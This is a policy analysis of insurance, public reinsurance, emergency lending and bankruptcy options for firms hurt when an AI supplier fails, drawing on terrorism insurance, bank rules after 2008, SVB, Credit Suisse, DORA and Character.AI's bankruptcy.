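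The government would get something in return, such as security requirements, disclosure rules or a premium. It could also share summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which would help insurers set prices. Trout and colleagues prefer this structure to American terrorism insurance, which they call "a straight subsidy" that has caused some moral hazard.

An industry layer would be harder to build for AI than for nuclear power. Nuclear operators split the $13 billion across dozens of reactors. If three AI developers had to share the same amount equally, each would owe more than $4 billion, possibly just after a disaster had driven away its investors and customers. A British scheme would also have to collect from American companies, perhaps through a levy on their UK sales.

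CSIS, a Washington think tank, also favours layers but would introduce them in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers actually exclude. Congress would prepare the backstop in the meantime, but CSIS argues that approving one before the data exist would mean acting "in the dark". The law would have to define which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. CSIS cites Merck's long dispute with its insurers as a warning about unclear wording.

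Abraham and Sharkey expect private insurers to cope with AI losses. CSIS argues that if they are right, a government backstop would cost nothing because it would never pay out. But the promise of public money can change behaviour even if none is paid, as seems to have happened at the American banks that were approved for public money and never took it.

China is using insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. According to CSIS, guidelines from March 2026 call for a national risk reserve to support specialised insurance in priority sectors, with pilots in three regions. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content has infringed someone's copyright, image or reputation. CSIS does not mention a catastrophe trigger or layers like those in American schemes, and an outage at an AI supplier is a different risk from those in PICC's policy.

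| Scheme | What triggers it | Who pays, in order | Price of the state's promise | Safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism cover | The Treasury certifies terrorism, and insured losses pass $200m | Insurer's retention, then the state 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent, up to $100bn | Nothing in advance; a surcharge on policyholders later | None in the act |
| Pool Re | The Treasury certifies terrorism | Insurers, Pool Re's reserves and reinsurers, then the Treasury without limit | About half of premiums and a quarter of investment returns | Left to Pool Re and insurers |
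| Price-Anderson Act | A nuclear accident harms the public | Operator's insurer, then all large reactor operators, then whatever Congress decides | No fixed payment to buy for large reactors | Federal licensing and inspection |
| Trout's public insurer | A disaster too large for private insurers | The state, on the developer's behalf | A compulsory fee for each training run | Lower fees for lower estimated risk |
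| Trout and colleagues' layers | Losses beyond private capacity | Insurers, a developers' mutual and bond investors, then the state | Possibly a premium | Possibly security and disclosure rules |
| CSIS's staged backstop | A defined model failure, above a set loss, that a named authority certifies | Private insurance, an industry pool, then the state | Not set | Licensed bodies to check AI systems, as a separate measure |

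### Would the schemes pay for a firm's own stoppage?

Trout's public insurer would protect developers against claims from people their models had harmed. The distributor could gain from it only by winning a claim against its supplier, and standard contracts limit such claims to a year's fees. The layers Trout and colleagues propose are also mainly for disasters that developers cause. CSIS's backstop might help, since it would cover losses that hit thousands of policyholders at once, but only if their policies covered stoppages.

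A scheme for stoppages would have to reinsure the policies that AI-dependent firms buy for their own lost income. The insurer with 2,000 distributors as customers illustrates the American formula. It collects £40 million a year in premiums and owes £800 million when the shared model fails. It pays the first £8 million itself, a retention equal to 20 percent of its premiums. The state pays 80 percent of the remaining £792 million, or £634 million, and the insurer pays the other £158 million. The insurer's total is £166 million, more than four years of premiums, which could bankrupt it if it sells nothing else.

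The state could cap each insurer's total share of the losses. With a £60 million cap, for instance, the insurer would lose a year and a half of premiums and probably survive. But once it had reached the cap, it would lose nothing more by insuring another 1,000 customers of the same supplier. The state would therefore need to charge for the extra customers, or limit how many it would reinsure for any one supplier.

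The distributor would deal only with its insurer and receive its £400,000 as an ordinary claim, without having to persuade a minister or a bank to help. That could be quicker than a new loan scheme, but only for firms that had bought a policy.

### Would public cover crowd out private cover?

American experience with terrorism insurance is mildly reassuring. Insurers' retention rose from 7 percent of premiums in 2003 to 20 percent, where it has stayed for years, and private reinsurers now cover much more terrorism risk than they did when the scheme began. Congress raised the retention gradually, which allowed insurers to adjust. Yet after more than two decades the Treasury still judges that the private market could not cope alone. The risk may be uninsurable, or insurers may never have had to learn to do without help that costs them nothing in advance. Naamane reports that insurers would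 probably limit cover or leave some markets if the scheme ended, but much of the evidence comes from insurers, who benefit from the scheme.

The danger for AI cover depends on how large losses must be before public money starts to pay. A $200 million trigger would be far too low, because an AI scheme would then pay for events that the market already handles. Private insurers bore their losses from the CrowdStrike failure without public help, and even the lowest estimate of those losses was well above $200 million.

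The Federal Insurance Office has also simulated the kind of failure that might justify public cover. Attackers take over a company that issues digital certificates, which websites and computer systems use to prove their identity, and cancel vast numbers of them. One company's failure stops many others, as it would with an AI supplier. For 13 larger insurers, the average loss was about $118 million a year, or 4 percent of their cyber premiums, but the loss expected once in 1,000 years was $13.9 billion, more than five years of those premiums. These figures do not account for policy exclusions, so actual claims would be smaller. Insurers could easily charge enough to cover the average loss, but holding enough capital for the 1-in-1,000-year loss would be very expensive.

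Public reinsurance can also weaken insurers' incentive to promote safety. Above the retention in the American formula, a customer's backup that prevents £100,000 of losses saves the insurer only £20,000, so the insurer has less reason to offer a discount for it or check that it works. The state could correct this by charging insurers less for reinsurance on customers with tested backups. Insurers would then have to report which customers had them, and the state would have to check a sample.

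### Who would certify an AI catastrophe?

In the United States, the Treasury secretary decides what counts as terrorism under the federal terrorism insurance scheme. The secretary did not certify even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Certifying a catastrophe commits public money, which gives a finance minister a reason to refuse. But if thousands of firms are about to close, the minister will be under pressure to certify an event that does not quite meet the definition.

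The cause of an AI failure may also be unclear for months. Nobody has confirmed whether the outages of 3 September 2026 had a common cause. The American Academy of Actuaries told the Treasury that publicly identifying a cyberattacker could take a long time, which would leave insurers unsure whether the terrorism scheme applied. CSIS's proposal to define a category of model failure would have a similar problem, because after a failure the supplier might blame its data centre, the data centre's operator might blame a software update, and customers might blame the model.

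A scheme could pay before the cause of a failure is known, for example whenever an AI service with more than 1,000 business customers in the country had been unavailable for seven days. An independent body could confirm the outage, much as the Cyber Monitoring Centre already rates British cyber incidents. The state could investigate the cause later and try to recover money from whoever was responsible. No AI outage so far has lasted close to seven days.

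This rule would miss a model that kept running but gave wrong answers, and it could lead to disputes over a service that was slow or only partly working. Someone would still have to judge those cases. For a plain outage, a seven-day rule would leave the distributor's insurer two weeks to pay before the distributor ran out of cash.

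## What can be borrowed from the rules for failing banks?

Public reinsurance helps only firms that hold an insurance policy. An uninsured distributor would need a loan within three weeks. Central banks have long experience of emergency lending, and since 2008 governments have also written rules meant to let a bank fail without a rescue. The rules on preparing for trouble suit AI-dependent firms fairly well, but the rules on whom to lend to are a poor fit, because nobody can judge whether a firm that has stopped operating is financially sound without knowing when its AI will work again.

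### Bagehot's rule

The classic rule for lending in a panic comes from Walter Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873), which argued that the Bank of England should lend as much as people asked for, at a very high interest rate, on good security. Perry Mehrling specifies security that "would be good in normal times", since almost everything loses value in a panic. The economist Thomas Humphrey describes the right borrowers as sound banks that are temporarily short of cash. Bagehot mostly judged soundness by the collateral, calling sound borrowers "the people who have good security to offer", so the Bank had less need to study each borrower's accounts.

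Bagehot described the high rate as "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity" that would keep away borrowers who did not need the money. In *Bagehot for beginners*, Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini suggest it was instead meant to stop people from borrowing at the central bank in ordinary times and lending the money on at a profit. They also find that the Bank lent more freely after 1847 while reducing its own exposure to default. Emergency lending on good collateral therefore need not encourage recklessness, but many firms stopped by an AI failure have no such collateral.

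Lending freely to AI-dependent firms would mean a standing promise to lend to every firm that qualified, with no fixed limit on the total. The Bank of England could keep such a promise because banks and dealers brought it standard bills that it knew how to value. A lender that has to examine 1,000 food distributors one by one cannot lend freely in the week they need the money.

A high interest rate would discourage unnecessary applications but hardly affect precautions. Suppose an emergency loan costs the distributor 15 percent a year and an ordinary one 7 percent. Borrowing £300,000 for a year would then cost £24,000 more, enough to deter a rival with four months of cash. But if the distributor has a 5 percent chance each year of needing the loan, the higher rate costs it an average of only £1,200 a year, much less than a second AI supplier would. The £1 million it loses in the stoppage,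 which the loan does not refund, gives it a stronger reason to take precautions.

Good collateral is the hardest condition to meet. The distributor rents its warehouse, leases its vans and sells food that spoils. Its most valuable asset is its restaurants' habit of ordering from it, which a bank cannot seize and sell. But if an insurer has accepted a £400,000 claim and not yet paid it, a bank could lend against the claim quite safely, so Bagehot's rule would favour firms that had bought cover. A state guarantee for an uninsured distributor departs from the rule, because taxpayers take on the risk that collateral would have removed.

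### Sound for how long?

A bank in a panic mostly owns loans and bonds that keep earning interest, but a firm that has stopped operating loses part of its value every week. Suppose the distributor permanently loses 4 percent of its original customers for each week of the outage. Before the outage, it earned £200,000 a week over the cost of goods, and it still has to pay £150,000 a week in running costs. Ignoring interest, the loan it needs and its ability to repay change as follows.

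| Length of outage | Loan needed | Customers lost | Weekly profit afterwards | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | £150,000 | 16 percent | £18,000 | About 8 weeks |
| 5 weeks | £300,000 | 20 percent | £10,000 | 30 weeks |
| 6 weeks | £450,000 | 24 percent | £2,000 | More than 4 years |
| 7 weeks | £600,000 | 28 percent | A loss of £6,000 | Never |

A firm that looks creditworthy if the outage lasts five weeks is insolvent if it lasts seven, unless it can cut wages and leases to match its reduced trade. At the end of week three, the bank has to decide whether to lend. The AI supplier knows the most about the repair, but it may not know when it will be finished, and it has a reason to sound hopeful because its customers are deciding whether to leave.

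The same wrong guess about the date would also spoil every loan to the supplier's customers at once.

The state could lend a week's costs at a time and decide each Friday whether to lend again. This limits how much it can lose on a bad guess, but after two weekly loans it would have £300,000 at stake and would probably lose most of it by refusing a third. So the commitment problem would return every week.

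### The rules written after 2008

In 2008 governments rescued banks on terms they had to improvise. Regulators afterwards tried to make bank failures both rarer and less damaging.

Regulators began with capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. International standards require about 30 banks whose failure would damage the world's financial system to hold extra capital worth 1 to 3.5 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank with £500 billion of risk-weighted assets and a 2 percent surcharge needs another £10 billion of capital. Its owners have more to lose from a bad bet, and the bank can reduce the surcharge by becoming smaller or less connected to other banks.

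Large banks must also plan for their own failure. In the US, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which insures deposits, can reject a plan that is not credible and order changes. Managers and lenders have more reason to believe that the government will refuse a rescue if it has a workable way to close a bank.

Regulators can now impose losses on creditors as well as owners, by cancelling a failing bank's bonds or turning them into shares. Under EU rules, owners and creditors must generally absorb losses equal to at least 8 percent of the bank's liabilities and capital combined before an industry-financed fund can help. Investors who expect such losses should charge a risky bank more interest, as the parcel company's lenders would if they expected no rescue.

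The US also restricted emergency lending after the Federal Reserve used it in 2008 to save the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires such lending to go through programmes that are open to a broad group of solvent firms and approved by the Treasury secretary. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, at least five firms must be eligible.

A similar limit on the British government would have blocked the loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover, but not a programme for 1,000 customers of a failed AI supplier. Because firms that fail alone would get no help, the limit could make a widely used supplier more attractive and lead to the kind of crowding that Farhi and Tirole describe among banks.

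### Silicon Valley Bank's customers

In March 2023 governments had to apply these rules in a real crisis. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced a loss on 8 March, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits, and tried to withdraw roughly $100 billion more the next morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

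Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor, and about 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured. On 12 March the government nevertheless promised full repayment to every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed that weekend. To do so, it used an exception to the rule that the FDIC must choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank. The government did not protect shareholders or the holding company's bondholders, and senior managers lost their jobs. The FDIC estimated in November 2023 that protecting the uninsured depositors of both banks had cost $16.3 billion, which it charged to larger banks.

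SVB's depositors resemble AI-dependent firms more closely than the bank does. Many were sound companies that, without government protection, could not have paid their staff because an outside supplier, their bank, had failed. Roku, which makes streaming devices, had $487 million at SVB, about 26 percent of its cash. Because regulators protected all deposits, a finance director who had spread the firm's money over several banks ended up no better off than one who had not. A government that covered all the losses of a failed AI supplier's customers would similarly reward firms that had no backup. However, SVB's depositors wanted their own money back, while the AI supplier's customers would be asking for someone else's.

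The Federal Reserve also offered banks one-year loans against their bonds, charging only slightly more than the market rate. It lent up to the bonds' face value, even when their market price was lower. By January 2024 some banks were profiting by borrowing from the programme and depositing the money at the Federal Reserve at a higher rate, until it raised the interest rate on the loans. If Bignon and colleagues are right, high rates were meant to prevent this kind of profit.

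SVB might have borrowed enough to last longer if it had prepared. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had pledged little collateral in advance, had not tested its access to emergency loans in 2022 and could not move its securities quickly enough when the run began. Supervisors had known of many other weaknesses. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

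### Credit Suisse

Switzerland had a plan for its second-largest bank, Credit Suisse, that would have turned bonds into shares and kept the bank open. On 19 March 2023, the government instead arranged the bank's sale to its rival UBS for 3 billion Swiss francs. The state agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion, and it guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans. UBS gave up both guarantees that August, before the state had paid for any losses.

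The shareholders received less than half of what their shares were worth the Friday before. The regulator, FINMA, cancelled about 16 billion francs of special bonds designed to absorb losses, so their owners got nothing. Bondholders normally lose money only after shareholders have lost everything. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the cancellation was unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

An international review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, concluded that the official plan could have worked. But ministers preferred a merger because they feared how markets would react to trying the plan for the first time on a bank of that size. The plan still had some value, since it gave the government an alternative when it bargained with UBS. Neither firms that depend on AI nor the government's own advisers should assume that a government will follow a prewritten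 rule the first time it becomes expensive.

### Supervising the suppliers

Banks rely on a few technology companies that bank supervisors did not traditionally oversee. Outside suppliers caused a third of the IT failures in the EU's first annual report on the subject, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and a newer British regime both let financial regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly.

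| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the suppliers | The three European authorities for banking, insurance and markets | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice |
| Number by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Cloud companies | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, among others | The same four |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Not designated | Not designated |
| What suppliers must do | Show sound risk management, supply information, accept inspections and respond to recommendations | Manage risks to their important services, test them, report incidents and plan for ending a service |
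| Pressure on those that refuse | Daily penalties | Public censure or limits on serving financial firms |

The European authorities chose their 19 suppliers from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in essential work and how easily customers could replace it. The list also includes IBM, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, according to PwC Legal.

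The EU act sets a penalty of up to 1 percent of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to comply, for up to six months (European Union, 2022). A company with sales of $365 billion a year would pay at most $10 million a day, or about $1.8 billion in total, which is half a percent of its annual sales. PwC Legal (2026) noted that no supplier had faced enforcement by July 2026. Some of the designated companies are European subsidiaries of American groups, and *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over the cloud providers.

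In Britain, oversight of the four cloud companies began on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The regime covers only the services that the financial system depends on, so it would cover a model that Google sells through its cloud only if the model were part of such a service.

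The British rules resemble the bank rules on planning for failure. Bank of England (2024), a statement of what supervisors expect, sets eight requirements, including one on how a supplier would end a service. Suppliers must also assess themselves and test how they would cope with serious disruption. According to PwC, they have 12 months from designation to document the people, technology and other resources behind each important service. The deadline for the four cloud companies is July 2027.

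In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December, the Treasury had designated only the cloud providers.

The EU may be the first to supervise AI developers directly. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Pinsent Masons reports that the authorities have already asked some designated suppliers how they manage the risks of the most advanced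 AI models.

Neither regime pays a firm whose supplier has failed, and both leave financial firms responsible for their own arrangements. Non-financial firms have no rights under either regime. The distributor may still benefit if its AI model runs in a data centre that becomes more reliable because banks use it too.

### Three rules for firms outside finance

Since 2015, large banks have had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. An equivalent rule for AI-dependent firms would set a minimum number of days they must be able to stay in business without their main AI system. A firm can work out how long it would last by dividing its cash by what it would lose each day. The distributor would last 21 days if fully stopped, or 63 if staff could keep half its trade going by telephone and so cut the weekly loss to £50,000.

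Suppose a rule requires firms to be able to survive for 35 days after an AI failure. The distributor would need £750,000 in cash without a fallback, but only £250,000 with one, which it already has. A rule stated in days therefore rewards working fallbacks as well as savings. An AI-dependent firm can also predict its cash needs better than a bank can, because wages and rent fall due on known dates, while a bank's depositors can all withdraw their money in an afternoon.

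In an outage, the firm must be free to spend the money it was required to set aside. The economist Charles Goodhart illustrated the danger of forbidding this with a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and sees one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because a local rule requires one taxi to wait at the station at all times.

Tested fallback procedures are a second candidate. British regulators already require banks and some other financial firms to set the longest tolerable disruption for each important service, and to show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. The distributor might test its fallback by planning one depot's routes by hand for a day every few months. SVB's experience suggests that an official should ask for the date and result of the last test rather than a copy of the plan.

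Limits on relying on one supplier are harder to design. Bank rules generally cap a bank's exposure to a single borrower at 25 percent of its best-quality capital. Suppose the distributor puts half its customers on each of two AI suppliers, and each supplier has a 1 percent chance of a long failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the distributor has about a 2 percent chance of losing half its trade and almost no chance of losing all of it. It can survive nine weeks on half its trade, so the split is worth having even if it cannot move customers between suppliers.

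But a split can make things worse. If the distributor uses one supplier to forecast demand and the other to plan routes, and needs both to deliver anything, the chance of a complete stoppage doubles to about 2 percent. A cap on each supplier's share of the work would treat the two arrangements alike. A better rule would measure how much of the business would survive the loss of any one supplier.

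Regulators are pushing financial firms to rely less on single suppliers. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reports that EU clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, are under pressure to use more than one cloud company. According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*, the European Central Bank recommends that financial institutions map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions. But the choice of suppliers is limited. Raconteur quotes minutes in which the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of industry representatives, concluded that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision".

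### The case against copying bank rules

The obvious objection is cost, which depends on the firm. To last 35 days without a fallback instead of 21, the distributor must hold another £300,000. If it could otherwise use that money to repay a loan with an interest rate 6 percentage points above what its savings earn, the reserve costs £18,000 a year. The distributor makes £2.6 million a year in profit, so it is worth about £26 million to owners who want a 10 percent return. A 1 percent yearly chance of a five-week outage that would close it therefore costs them an average of £260,000 a year, which gives them ample reason to hold the cash without any rule.

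A rule would change the distributor's behaviour only if its owners misjudged the danger or expected a rescue. It would be hardest on firms that make hardly any profit, such as many of the transport companies with no cash reserves, and might force some to close that would never have had an outage. Supervision also costs money. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Suppliers could pass any charge on to customers.

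A deeper objection is that an AI failure does not involve a run. Depositors withdraw money partly because they expect others to, so a believable promise can end a panic by itself. Humphrey notes that, ideally, the announcement would be enough, without any lending by the central bank. An announcement cannot restart an AI model, and although a guarantee can calm the suppliers of a firm that has stopped operating, the firm still has no sales. A government that made the same promise to AI-dependent firms would therefore have to expect to pay out.

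Bank rules also depend on a supervisor that knows the bank and can take it over during a weekend. The UK has more than 8,000 private firms with at least 250 employees, plus many smaller ones like the distributor, and no authority examines how they would work without AI. Even close supervision did not make SVB fix its problems.

The EU has adopted part of this approach without relying on a single supervisor. Its NIS2 directive requires medium and large firms in many sectors to plan for business continuity and manage risks from their suppliers, and national authorities check that they do. The directive covers food wholesalers, so it would probably apply to the distributor if the company operated in the EU. It does not specify how many days offline firms must prepare for or how much cash they must hold in reserve.

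Compulsory precautions are most justified for firms such as water and energy companies, whose existing regulators could require a tested way to operate without AI. Britain also has a procedure for keeping an essential supplier running after it becomes insolvent, and used it in 2021 for Bulb, an energy company with more than a million customers. The distributor's restaurant customers can order elsewhere the same day, so a lender or insurer that asks to see its latest fallback test could do most of what a supervisor would.

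## Is it different when the failing firm is an AI supplier?

If the food distributor closes, its restaurants can order elsewhere the same day, but if the company that runs its AI model closes, 2,000 distributors may stop at once. A government that refuses to help the AI supplier may then have to decide whether to help thousands of its customers, which gives the supplier a claim to rescue that a single distributor lacks. But the customers need the service regardless of who owns it, so a government can protect them without protecting the supplier's shareholders.

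An AI supplier has a stronger claim to a rescue when its customers are badly prepared. If every distributor had a tested backup, a minister could let the supplier close. The supplier can therefore gain from being hard to leave, and customers who expect the state to keep it open have less reason to pay for a second supplier.

### The argument over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that banks, private equity and perhaps a federal "backstop" could help finance the company's computing infrastructure. She was discussing the cost of building it, not asking for help after an outage or an attack. ProgramBusiness' *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Rejects Idea Of Federal Bailout* (2025) reports that she then withdrew the suggestion, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

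David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He counted at least five major American companies building the most advanced models and said that "if one fails, others will take its place". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, writing, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*.

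Altman had also said in an interview that the government would probably end up as AI's "insurer of last resort", Common Dreams reported. According to the technology site CIOL, he accepted this role for catastrophes, such as an AI cyberattack on a whole country, and rejected it for commercial failure. But a long outage at a supplier that is running out of money could be both a catastrophe and a commercial failure.

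Senator Elizabeth Warren was unconvinced. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she pointed out that OpenAI had asked the administration in writing for tax credits, loans and loan guarantees. She suspected that the company was tying itself so closely to the economy that the government would have "no choice but to step in". Weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that a reversal of AI investment "would risk recession". He did not propose a rescue, but a lender could reasonably have taken the remark as a hint of one.

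Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, makes the fullest case against rescuing suppliers. He argues that ordinary bankruptcy suits technology companies but not large banks, whose depositors could lose access to their money for months. Under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, a company can keep trading while a court holds off its creditors. He also thinks that saving jobs is a weak argument for a rescue, since OpenAI employs roughly 4,000 people, while General Motors employed 242,000 in 2008. His claim that generative AI brings little economic benefit is less persuasive, because some firms cannot operate without it.

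Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a resolution against AI bailouts on 28 October 2026. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, explains that it is non-binding and would not change existing aid or bankruptcy laws. Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, reports that 13 House Democrats backed it, six days before their party won control of Congress. Casar wants a vote early in the new Congress.

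*Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (Casar, 2026) would have the House oppose emergency loans, debt guarantees and share purchases to rescue insolvent AI firms, or financial firms exposed to them. Insolvent AI firms would go through ordinary bankruptcy, in a way that "supports workers and consumers". The House would also oppose special help meant to sustain such a firm's operations. Read strictly, that could rule out paying to keep a service running for a few weeks while its customers leave.

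Some protection may exist whatever Congress decides. Dayen (2026) argues in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that private equity groups have placed risky loans, including loans to the AI industry, in life insurers they own. If such an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. This protects the policyholders, but it also gives the insurer's owners less to fear from a bad loan to an AI company.

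### The case for keeping the service running

Scherer takes seriously the argument that the digital economy depends on cloud companies whose business is now closely tied to AI. He proposes treating cloud services as a public utility. That reform would take years, so it would not help a distributor whose supplier is closing this week.

The best argument for public money is that the customers would pay to keep the service going but cannot organise in time. Suppose a supplier collects £10 million a week from its customers, including the 2,000 distributors. Running its existing models costs £8 million, of which £6 million is rent for computers and £2 million varies with use. It spends another £6 million on training new models and £5 million on old debts, so it goes bankrupt. The court lets it stop training and suspends the debt payments, but worried customers withdraw 40 percent of the business.

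| Each week | Before bankruptcy | In bankruptcy, if all customers stay | In bankruptcy, if 40 percent of business leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from customers | £10m | £10m | £6m |
| Running existing models | £8m | £8m | £7.2m |
| Training new models | £6m | Nothing | Nothing |
| Payments on old debts | £5m | Nothing | Nothing |
| Surplus or shortfall | £9m shortfall | £2m surplus | £1.2m shortfall |

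Keeping the service open for 12 weeks would then cost £14.4 million more than the customers pay. Even if the 2,000 distributors covered all of that, each would owe only £7,200 to avoid a stoppage that might cost it £1 million. But each distributor would rather the others paid, and nobody can collect from 2,000 firms in a few days. The state could pay first and collect from the distributors later.

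One payment to the supplier would also replace thousands of emergency loans to its customers. If a bank knew the service would keep running for 12 weeks, it would not have to guess how long a borrower's outage might last.

This argument does not justify saving the whole company. If the state also paid for the training and the old debts, the shortfall over the same 12 weeks would be about £146 million. The extra £132 million would mostly benefit the supplier's lenders and owners. Paying only for the service still creates some moral hazard, because customers would get a free 12-week substitute for a backup.

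### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, shows how a service can outlive the company that owns it. It filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million of debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It had also faced lawsuits over harm to users. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its business in court papers as unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

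The service stayed up during the sale, but the company warned users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut the platform if no bidder wanted to run it. Disney's opening offer of $20 million was for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims, which alone would not have kept the chatbots running.

A bidder did appear. On 2 December the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform and its AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and that Disney had won its licence. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the winning bid at $24.7 million and says that the sale covers 21 million accounts. Adult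 users are to keep their accounts and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer.

The sale was not final as of early December. State regulators objected to it, and the court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the sale around 31 December, 80 days after it filed.

Character.AI's shareholders will probably get little or nothing. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, but creditors are paid first in a bankruptcy, and the two winning bids add up to little more than the company's debts, before deducting the costs of the case. According to a court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is selling its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. This makes it easier to find a buyer, but people with claims against the old company may have to share whatever it has left.

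Character.AI has so far survived without a public rescue, but it mainly served individuals, who can still go to work if they lose a chatbot for a week.

### Why a large model supplier would be harder

Few companies could afford to take over a leading model supplier. In November 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average, and expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue above $20 billion, ITPro reports. A court could let a bankrupt company abandon many commitments to future data centres, so a buyer might need to pay only for the computers that serve existing customers. Even then, the most likely buyers would be the largest technology companies. Scherer warns that governments tend to readily approve such takeovers in a crisis, leaving the market more concentrated.

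Lenders may control the computers an AI supplier uses, because suppliers often rent data centres from separate companies that borrowed to build them. Claudia Koon Ghee Wee reports in Internet Policy Review that one such company issued $27.3 billion of debt for a Meta campus in Louisiana. If the leases end and the property has lost too much value, Meta must make a capped payment under certain conditions. These terms cover how investors are repaid, but not whether a service running there could continue or move.

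For a while, a bankruptcy court can usually stop creditors from seizing the supplier's own property. It can do less if the data centre belongs to another company that has defaulted on its own loans. In the example above, a lender that took over the computers could end the service by renting them to a rival for £7 million a week instead of £6 million, even if every customer had stayed.

Customers also build their own systems around a model. Wee notes that moving a service may require data, encryption keys, licences, staff and replacement capacity, and that exporting the data may not preserve what a proprietary model did. The distributor could take its order history to a new supplier, but not the forecasting model trained on it.

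Wee uses the term "continuity-funding gap" for the shortfall between the money a service needs to continue, move or close safely and the funds available in time. Either the state or private lenders can fill it. When the British cloud company UKCloud went into liquidation in October 2022, the Cabinet Office provided £20 million of working capital and agreed to cover some of the liquidator's costs. Public bodies that used UKCloud had moved to other suppliers by February 2023, reportedly without unexpected disruption, and the service then ended. When the American data-centre operator Cyxtera filed for Chapter 11 in June 2023, some of its lenders offered up to $200 million, and the company reported no interruption.

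Cyxtera's lenders presumably expected to recover more from a running business than from a closed one. Lenders to an AI supplier might prefer to close it, since a rival may pay more for the chips than anyone would pay for the company. UKCloud's failure is a closer model for a government, because the UK government paid for customers to leave and let the company close. But those customers were public bodies, so the state was largely protecting its own services.

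### Would rivals take a failed supplier's place?

Sacks is probably right that the industry would survive the loss of one company. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* makes a similar case, citing the threat by almost all of OpenAI's employees to move to Microsoft when the board dismissed Altman. A move like that would help Microsoft but hurt OpenAI's customers, who need some of those engineers to keep the old service running.

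Whether customers could move to another supplier depends first on spare capacity. Suppose five equal suppliers share the market and one closes. The other four can absorb all its work only if each supplier was using no more than 80 percent of its computers. At 90 percent, they could absorb less than half. Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, which suggests that the leading suppliers had little to spare.

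The failed supplier's computers would still exist, and rivals could rent them if the lenders agreed, much as Anthropic rents a data centre from SpaceXAI's group. Altman has suggested that governments build a reserve of computing power for their own use. That reserve could in principle host a failed supplier's model for a few weeks.

Switching suppliers also takes time. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails can switch in an afternoon, but UKCloud's customers took about four months, while public money paid for the old service. If the distributor needed six weeks to connect a new model and check its forecasts against past orders, it would run out of cash halfway through, even if a rival supplier wanted its business.

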